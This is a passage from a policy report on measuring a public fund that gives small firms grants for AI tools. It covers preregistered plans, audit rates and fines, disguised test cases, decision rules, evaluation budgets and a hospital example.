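3. When the program ends, they publish the plan and the random number. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the string matches.

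The random number matters because there may be few possible plans. If the fund draws three indicators from a public list of ten, there are only 120 combinations, and a consultant could try each one until it matched.

A matching string proves that the managers wrote the plan in advance, but not that nobody leaked it. Managers could also publish strings for five different plans and later open only the most flattering one, so the register should accept only one string for each program and show if an agency never opens it.

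### How much hangs on the number

Lower stakes weaken the motive for every kind of gaming, judging by the paperwork model and the evidence from Chicago's schools. But people may still game an indicator when only a few hundred pounds depend on it. Clist notes that people feel losses more keenly than equal gains, so putting even 5 percent of a budget at risk could change behavior a lot.

It is safer to use different indicators for payment and for learning. Clist argues that a single indicator can't easily serve both purposes. The Gujarat researchers kept the two separate. Near the end of the experiment, engineers repeated readings at factories under the old system without warning the auditors, and the researchers didn't pass the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. They could measure how false the old reports were partly because those auditors had no reason to prepare for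 a check.

The example fund could pay firms for things they control and that are easy to confirm, such as letting inspectors in and fixing the faults they find. It could then measure the share of planted errors that staff catch in a random sample of firms, and use that measure only to judge the program. Inspectors would give the fund averages and never name a firm. Managers will be tempted to break this rule when an inspector finds a firm that catches nothing, and if they do it once, other firms will hear about it. The fund would be wise to agree in advance on one exception, for a danger serious enough to need immediate action.

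Paired indicators help when firms shift effort toward what is measured and away from other work. The fund matches each indicator with a second one that should get worse if firms neglect something to improve the first. The English hospital that cut waits for new eye patients would have looked very different if officials had also counted delayed follow-up appointments.

| Indicator | What firms might neglect | Partner |
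|---|---|---|
| Reported errors fixed within five days | Looking for errors that nobody has reported | Unreported errors that an outsider finds |
| Planted errors caught in the hiring tool | Other AI tools | Planted errors caught in a tool chosen at random |
| Firms that complete the program | Firms with risky tools | Completion rate among lenders and other high-risk firms |

The EPA agreed to something similar when its inspectors recommended regularly screening its monitors against other pollution measurements. A partner indicator catches only the neglect that somebody foresaw. Payments should not depend on it, because firms paid for both indicators would have a reason to neglect something that neither one measures.

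Incident reports need different treatment because punishment discourages them. A fund should never take back a grant when a firm admits to an incident, but it can when a firm hides one. Suppose a firm caught hiding an incident loses its £10,000 grant, and the fund discovers one hidden incident in ten. Hiding an incident then has an expected cost of £1,000, so a firm that expects reporting to cost more than that in staff time and lost customers will keep quiet. The fund can lower the cost of reporting by making the form short and sending it to a separate office that keeps the firm's name confidential.

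### What an audit has to threaten

Some false reports will still arrive, and the fund can calculate how many audits would make them unprofitable. Suppose a firm has done none of the promised safety work but could claim its £10,000 grant, *G*, by saying that it had. The fund audits a share *p* of firms at random. A firm that it catches repays the grant and pays a fine, *F*. Lying gains the firm *G* and costs it *p*(*G* + *F*) on average, so it stops paying when

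*p*(*G* + *F*) > *G*, or *F* > *G*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

With a 10 percent audit rate, the fine must exceed £10,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or £90,000.

| Share of firms audited | The fine must exceed | Cost of auditing 1,000 firms' reports at £500 a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £190,000 | £25,000 |
| 10% | £90,000 | £50,000 |
| 20% | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| 50% | £10,000 | £250,000 |
| 100% | No fine needed | £500,000 |

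The formula assumes that audits catch every false report. If they catch only half, a 10 percent audit rate works like a 5 percent rate, and the fine has to exceed £190,000. The formula also assumes that firms care only about money and don't mind risk. Most owners are more honest and cautious than that, so a smaller fine would deter many of them.

Even so, fines of this size are unrealistic for small firms, which can't pay more than they own. If a bakery could pay at most £30,000, including the repaid grant, a larger fine would have no extra effect, and the fund would have to audit more than a third of firms to deter it. Courts and ministers would also balk at a £90,000 penalty over a £10,000 grant. If auditors wrongly fail 2 percent of the honest firms they check, then with 1,000 honest firms and a 10 percent audit rate, two would be billed £100,000 by mistake. Many careful firms would not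 apply because of that risk.

A better option is for the fund to pay £8,000 against receipts for software and training, and the last £2,000 when the firm reports that its safety checks are in place. A firm that lies in that report gains only £2,000 but must repay the full £10,000 if caught. Even without a fine, it should expect to lose money by lying once the audit rate exceeds 20 percent. Auditing 25 percent of firms would cost £125,000, or 1.25 percent of the fund. However, some firms will already have spent the £8,000 and struggle to repay it, which weakens the deterrent.

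Cheaper checks on more firms can also work better than thorough checks on a few. Suppose a £50 video call, in which an employee shows an inspector the last three decisions that somebody checked, exposes half of all false reports. Calling all 1,000 firms costs £50,000, the same as 100 visits, but raises the chance of catching a false report from 10 percent to 50 percent. Inspectors can use any remaining visits on firms whose calls went badly or whose reports contain suspicious patterns, such as bunching just above a threshold. They should keep some visits random, or firms will learn what looks suspicious and avoid it.

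A fund can put part of the penalty for false reporting on the consultants who sign off grantees' claims, since they depend on repeat business and have more to lose. In Gujarat, the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and it has made about 3 percent of factories post a bond against their future conduct. A bond would be a burden for a grantee such as a bakery. But if a consultant earns £1,000 a year from each of 50 grantees, and the fund would withdraw its approval over one false signature, the consultant has £50,000 a year at risk. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a false signature would cost the consultant £5,000 on average, which is more than any firm would pay to secure a final £2,000 grant payment.

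Verification also takes up firms' time, and it can cost more than it saves. Raising the example fund's audit rate from 10 to 20 percent would cost another £50,000, so it would have to deter five false claims of £10,000 each to break even. If almost no firms are lying, the money would be better spent on advising them. The fund could estimate how common false claims are by inspecting 100 firms at random in its first year, before it sets a permanent audit rate. Even if the inspectors found none, by the rule of three as many as 3 percent of the 1,000 firms could be making false claims, worth £300,000 in total.

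## What would a defensible set of indicators look like for one program?

A ministry could build indicators for the example fund by starting from the harms that the firms the fund supports might cause. Hospitals, tobacco inspectors and pollution regulators have separately used many parts of the set proposed here, but nobody has tried the whole set, so how well the parts would work together in small firms is partly a guess.

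The design assumes that 3,000 firms apply, that the fund awards its 1,000 grants by lottery, and that every applicant agrees in advance to tests and a survey, whether or not it wins. HM Treasury allows a grant program to make a survey compulsory for applicants, provided the advertising explains the requirement clearly.

### Naming the harms and choosing one outcome

Applicants would say on the form what they want to use AI for, and the managers would sort these uses by who could get hurt and how badly. Suppose three harms rank highest: lenders, lettings agents and employers wrongly turn people down, chatbots give customers bad advice, and firms reveal one customer's details to another. Nearly all the victims are outside the firm, so the managers should ask tenants, borrowers and job applicants which mistakes harm them most. They should also publish a list of the harms they decided not to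 measure, such as the effects of software that monitors a firm's own staff.

The fund then needs one outcome to judge itself by, because managers with eight outcomes can pick the most flattering one. The best candidate is a *failure rate*, the share of made-up cases that the firm gets wrong. Inspectors pose as ordinary customers and send the firm cases with a known right answer, such as a loan application from someone who clearly meets the lender's rules, or a request for another invented customer's address, which the firm should refuse. Some applications come in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. The inspectors record the firm's final response, so the test covers the AI tool, its settings and the staff who check it.

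Inspectors can send the same cases to firms that don't use AI. A lettings agent without AI can also wrongly reject a tenant, so comparing funded with unfunded firms accounts for the human mistakes that AI replaced.

American hospitals provide the closest precedent. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, tests whether their software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions by having hospitals enter invented patients and risky drug orders into their working systems. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) gave this test to a commercial product that supplies the warnings, and it scored 94 percent with every warning switched on. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 61 to 69 percent between 2017 and 2019, and individual hospitals ranged from about 24 to 100 percent.

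Co and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how each hospital set up the product. Two of them work for the product's maker, which has an interest in blaming the settings, but some hospitals did get a perfect score with it. A fund that relied on vendors' scores would miss this kind of gap.

The hospital scores also track harm. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5 percent increase in the score. Good management may explain both the higher scores and the fewer injuries, but few proxies for AI harm have been shown to correlate with harm at all.

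### Attacking an indicator

Before the fund adopts an indicator, its managers should try to cheat it. They could do this in six steps:

1. List everyone who can influence the number, including advisers, vendors, inspectors, the managers themselves and the minister.
2. Write down what each of them gains if the number improves.
3. Have someone play each part and look for the cheapest way to improve the number without making anybody safer.
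4. Compare the cost of each trick with the gain. Few firms would spend £3,000 on a trick to secure a £2,000 payment.
5. Change the indicator until the cheapest way to improve it is to do the real work. If that proves impossible, don't attach money to it.
6. Pay an outsider to try the remaining tricks at ten firms before the fund opens.

A firm trying to game the failure rate would look for the fake customers and treat them well. Inspectors can make this harder by spreading the fake cases over several months and keeping their number below about 5% of the firm's real cases. Afterwards they can ask staff to guess which customers were fake. If staff guess much better than chance, the measured failure rate shows only how the firm behaves when it knows someone is watching. A firm could also game the rate by approving everybody, so some of the fake customers should submit applications that deserve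 a refusal.

Some firms are too small for disguised tests. A bakery that hires twice a year would notice 20 strange applicants, so an inspector would have to run its hiring tool openly on a batch of invented applications. Lawyers would also need to check the disguised cases, since a fake loan application could be recorded in a credit register.

The managers can also game the indicators by choosing easy cases. American states had the same opportunity under a 1992 law, the Synar amendment, which required each state to send under-18s to try to buy tobacco from randomly chosen shops. A state with too many illegal sales could lose 40 percent of a federal grant. GAO's *Synar Amendment Implementation* (2001) reports that 43 states used 14- and 15-year-olds, although research suggested that such young buyers lower the measured rate of illegal sales. In 16 of those states, these buyers made more than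 half of the visits. Some states also picked shops from incomplete lists, and the federal agency in charge largely relied on states to check their own results.

The median share of shops that broke the law fell from 40 percent to 24 percent in two years. Some of that fall may be real, because another federal agency was penalising shops at the time, but the states' methods make it hard to tell how much. The penalty was also a weaker threat than it looked, because the government had never cut a state's grant over a missed target. The maximum penalty is now 10 percent of the grant, according to SAMHSA, the agency that oversees the scheme.

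Tests find more violations when they are realistic and when they are repeated. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which teenage smokers who dressed and talked as they liked had 5.7 times the odds of buying cigarettes as non-smokers who followed strict rules (plausible range 1.5 to 22). In another study, one visit caught about 16 percent of shops breaking the law, and two visits caught 25 percent. Invented customers should therefore make spelling mistakes, leave out details and get impatient, and about 20 of them should contact each firm.

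An outside body should write the cases and draw each firm's set at random from a shared bank, much as Leapfrog gives every hospital a slightly different test. Funded and unfunded firms would get cases from the same bank, so an easy bank would lower both groups' failure rates. This could hide a real improvement, but it would not make an ineffective fund look effective.

### The complete set

The managers would test each of the other indicators for gaming in the same way, then decide who collects it and what depends on it. The resulting set is below.

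| Indicator | What it tracks | Collector | Likely gaming | Counter-measure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in disguised test cases | Wrong results that reach people | Inspectors whom the fund assigns by lot and pays | Firms spot the fakes; managers choose easy cases | Realistic cases from an outside body | Decides the fund's future, never a firm's grant |
| Planted errors that staff catch | How carefully staff check the AI | The same inspectors | Staff take extra care during a visit | Plant errors in ordinary weeks, in a tool drawn at random | Learning |
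| Agreed safety checks in place | Whether firms did what they promised | Inspectors, by video call and random visit | Firms invent checks | Ask to see recent decisions; reclaim the grant for false reports | Releases a firm's last £2,000 |
| Cases handled, with and without AI | How many people are exposed | Automatic logs | Firms leave out a risky tool | Compare logs with software invoices | Turns rates into totals |
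| Survey of customers, applicants and staff | Problems that nobody reported | Survey company | Firms leave unhappy people off the list | Draw names from transaction records, including rejected applicants | Learning |
| Incident reports | Causes of harm, early warnings | Separate confidential office | Firms keep quiet | No penalty for reporting, a penalty for hiding | Learning, never a target |
| Estimated reporting rate | How far to trust the reports | Inspectors | Firms report only complaints that look like tests | Complain in the same way as real customers | Interprets the reports |
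| Safety work at unfunded firms | Deadweight | Inspectors | Firms drop out after losing the lottery | Make the inspection a condition of entry, and pay for the firm's time | Sets the size of future grants and who gets them |

Inspectors would estimate the reporting rate from the test cases that went wrong. In each one, the invented customer would complain to the firm, and the inspectors would check whether the complaint later appeared in the firm's incident reports. If 100 complaints produce 30 reports, the reporting rate for harms that customers notice is about 30 percent. The rate is probably lower for harms that nobody notices. The incident office would remove the invented incidents before counting the real ones.

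The survey would ask customers and applicants about decisions that seemed wrong, and staff about overruling the tool.

### Rules to write before the data arrive

The Treasury's annex *Test and Learn* (2026) tells officials to agree their decision criteria before testing and to record every later change to the program. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026) notes that a plan fixed in advance can also protect analysts from pressure to change their methods after an unflattering result.

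Suppose unfunded firms give invented customers a wrong result 15 percent of the time. The fund tests 150 funded and 150 unfunded firms after one year, and new samples of the same size after two years. It pools the results from both rounds and applies these rules.

| Result after two years | Decision |
|---|---|
| Funded firms' failure rate is at least 3 points lower, and their total number of wrong results is no higher | Expand |
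| The rate is at least 3 points lower, but the total is higher because funded firms handle more cases | Redesign, and stop funding the riskiest uses |
| The rate is 1 to 3 points lower | Redesign, and test for another year |
| The rate is less than 1 point lower, or higher | Close |
| Fewer than 80 percent of sampled firms took the test in either group | No expansion until the fund has better data |

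The second rule matters because the failure rate, like the harm rate, can fall while the total number of failures rises. The fund could still argue that the additional customers would have done worse elsewhere, but it should have to provide evidence.

If the standard deviation of failure rates across firms is 13 points, the 3-point and 1-point thresholds would lead to these decisions, ignoring the rules about totals and missing firms.

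| What the fund really achieves | Chance of expansion | Chance of redesign | Chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Under 1% | 17% | 83% |
| Failure rate 2 points lower | 17% | 65% | 17% |
| Failure rate 4 points lower | 83% | 17% | Under 1% |

Ministers should choose the thresholds according to what they would pay to prevent harm. A fall from 15 to 12 percent is a reduction of one fifth. If real incidents fell by the same proportion, the fund would prevent 8 of the 40 a year assumed earlier. That would cost £1.25 million per incident if the benefit lasted one year. Safety alone would hardly justify that, so productivity gains would have to justify most of the £10 million. If only £1,000 of each grant went on safety advice and testing, that part would cost £125,000 per incident prevented.

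The fund also needs an early warning of harm. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends that evaluators track at least one early indicator of harm when they study how a product affects its users. The fund could suspend new grants if its firms do at least 3 points worse than unfunded ones after the first year, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

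Incident reports will sometimes point the other way from the tests, so the managers should also decide in advance how to read each combination.

| Incident reports | Tested failure rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Firms are probably safer and more open, if the reporting rate has risen enough |
| Up | Up | Firms are probably less safe; look for a shared tool or a new use |
| Down | Down | Firms are probably safer, unless the reporting rate has fallen |
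| Down | Up | Firms are missing or hiding incidents |

When incident reports rise but test failures fall, the managers should first use the estimated reporting rate to check whether incidents have really increased. If that rate has barely changed, the tests are probably missing a kind of real harm, or firms are handling many more cases. The managers should then read the reports, write new test cases from them and delay any expansion until the next round, rather than dismiss the reports as a sign of openness.

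A change in how many planted errors staff catch helps the program decide what to redesign. If staff catch more of them but customers still get as many wrong results, the tools may be making more mistakes than before, or staff may be noticing errors without correcting them. Inspectors should record which version of each tool they tested, because a vendor's update could explain the change.

A minister could still overrule the table, since it may omit some of a program's benefits. But the minister should have to publish the reasons next to the result.

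### What it would cost

The set of indicators would cost roughly £700,000 over two years, at about £500 for a day's inspection and about £250 for sending a firm 20 test cases. The £500 is within the £300 to £900 a day that consultants charge, according to NCVO's *Creating an evaluation budget*, a guide for British charities.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing 300 test cases, 50 for each of six kinds of business | £60,000 |
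| Sending cases to 300 firms, twice | £150,000 |
| Planting errors at 100 funded firms, twice, with 40 repeat visits | £120,000 |
| Checking claims for the last payment, with 1,000 video calls and 50 visits | £75,000 |
| Two surveys of 2,000 people | £60,000 |
| Half-time incident office | £60,000 |
| Inspecting safety work at 100 unfunded firms | £50,000 |
| Analysis, outside oversight and unexpected costs | £125,000 |
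| Total | £700,000 |

That is 7 percent of the fund's £10 million, or enough to fund 70 grants. Excluding the payment checks and the incident office, which any careful fund would need anyway, the share is about 5.7 percent.

Official and professional norms for evaluation's share of a budget vary a lot. HM Treasury says there is no standard share, but expects pilots and new policies to spend proportionately more than routine ones. NCVO's very rough guide is 10 to 15 percent of a project's budget. AmeriCorps (2013), the US federal agency for volunteering, describes an old rule of 5 to 7 percent that had risen to around 10 percent. The Social Innovation Fund's *Evaluation Budgeting Quick Guide*, written for an American program that required rigorous evaluations, warns that 5 to 10 percent leads to "serious under-budgeting". It gives 15 to 20 percent as more realistic for a single-site trial,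 and 25 percent or more for some multi-site trials.

Large organisations spend much smaller shares. USAID, the US aid agency, had a guideline of 1 to 3 percent across its programs rather than for each project. AmeriCorps itself put 1.2 percent of its $975 million budget for 2024 into evaluation, according to Results for America (2024).

Program size explains much of this disagreement. Chaplowe and Legro (2024) point out in *Evaluation Budgeting*, written for a climate fund, that a $50,000 evaluation is 5 percent of a $1 million project but only 2.5 percent of a $2 million one. Likewise, the accuracy of the example fund's tests depends on how many firms inspectors test, and hardly at all on how many get grants. If the example fund grew tenfold, the tests and surveys would cost about the same, and the whole set of indicators would cost less than 2 percent of the fund.

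Spending 7 percent on evaluation is modest for a new £10 million program. DSIT set aside about 2 percent of the planned grants to evaluate its upskilling fund, although the UK government's own guidance says many AI projects need more evaluation than ordinary projects of similar size. If the ministry had to cut the evaluation budget, it should drop the survey first and then the second round of planted errors. It should keep the lottery, which costs almost nothing, and the disguised tests, because the decision rules depend on both.

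### A fund of 100 firms

A fund that gives £10,000 to each of 100 firms can't afford the full set of indicators, which would cost more than half of its £1 million. It could borrow test cases from the larger fund's bank and send them once to its 100 firms and to 100 that lost the lottery. That would cost £50,000. Video calls to all 100 funded firms would cost £5,000, and a simple analysis perhaps £25,000. The total is £80,000, or 8 percent of the fund, which is a higher share than the larger fund would spend, for much less information. A national office could collect the incident reports, and advisers could ask about planted errors and near misses during their existing visits.

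This test would reliably detect a fall in the failure rate only if the rate dropped from 15 percent to about 10 percent or lower. The managers therefore shouldn't apply the expansion and closure rules to their own results. Three such funds that used the same cases could pool their results and match the accuracy of the large fund. If only 100 firms applied, the fund could start 50 of them a year after the others, but it would then probably miss any fall that didn't cut the failure rate by about half.

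Confidentiality is also harder to protect at this size. If the fund supports four lenders, readers can infer a lot about each one from the lenders' average, so the managers should publish results only for groups of ten or more.

### A public hospital

A hospital keeps records on every patient and has staff who investigate harm, so it can use actual harm to patients as its main outcome. Suppose it receives public money for an AI tool that suggests drug doses on 20 wards. It randomly chooses the order in which the wards start using the tool. Pharmacists then read a random sample of patients' records, without knowing which wards have the tool, and count preventable drug injuries. Reading 2,000 records at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one pharmacist.

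These reviews also let the hospital estimate its reporting rate directly. If the pharmacists find 40 injuries and staff had reported 10 of them, the rate is 25 percent. The hospital could then interpret a rise in reports after the tool arrives much more easily than a small firm could.

Drug injuries may be too rare on 20 wards to give a quick result, so the hospital should also use Leapfrog's method of entering invented patients. Leapfrog's test includes harmless orders so that a hospital can't score well by switching on every warning. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that take more than six hours or report too many warnings on harmless orders, but it disqualifies fewer than 1 percent a year.

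The hospital's own staff enter the test orders and record what the software does, so an outsider should choose the day and watch. The test also measures only whether a warning appears, and a doctor may ignore it. To see whether doctors correct a bad dose, the hospital could place a few invented patients in their ordinary work, as long as a named pharmacist knows which patients are invented and stops those orders before anyone prepares the drug.

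The hospital should report the results by type of mistake. Classen and colleagues found that hospitals' average score rose from 54 percent in 2009 to 66 percent in 2018. But in 2018 hospitals scored 86 percent on basic warnings, such as allergies, and only 46 percent on more advanced ones, such as a drug that is dangerous for a patient with a particular illness. An AI tool would probably be most useful for advanced warnings, and its mistakes there would be hardest to spot.

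The decision rules would apply to the tool instead of a grant program. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) advises public bodies to set performance thresholds before full deployment, to train specialised staff to detect and respond to adverse events, and to decide eventually whether to renew, replace or retire each system. The hospital could expand the tool beyond the first five wards only if it misses fewer dangerous doses than the old software. It could withdraw the tool if injuries rise on the wards that have it, and replace it if doctors override most of its correct warnings. No ward manager's pay or budget should depend on these numbers, because the nurses and doctors who report drug errors work for those managers.
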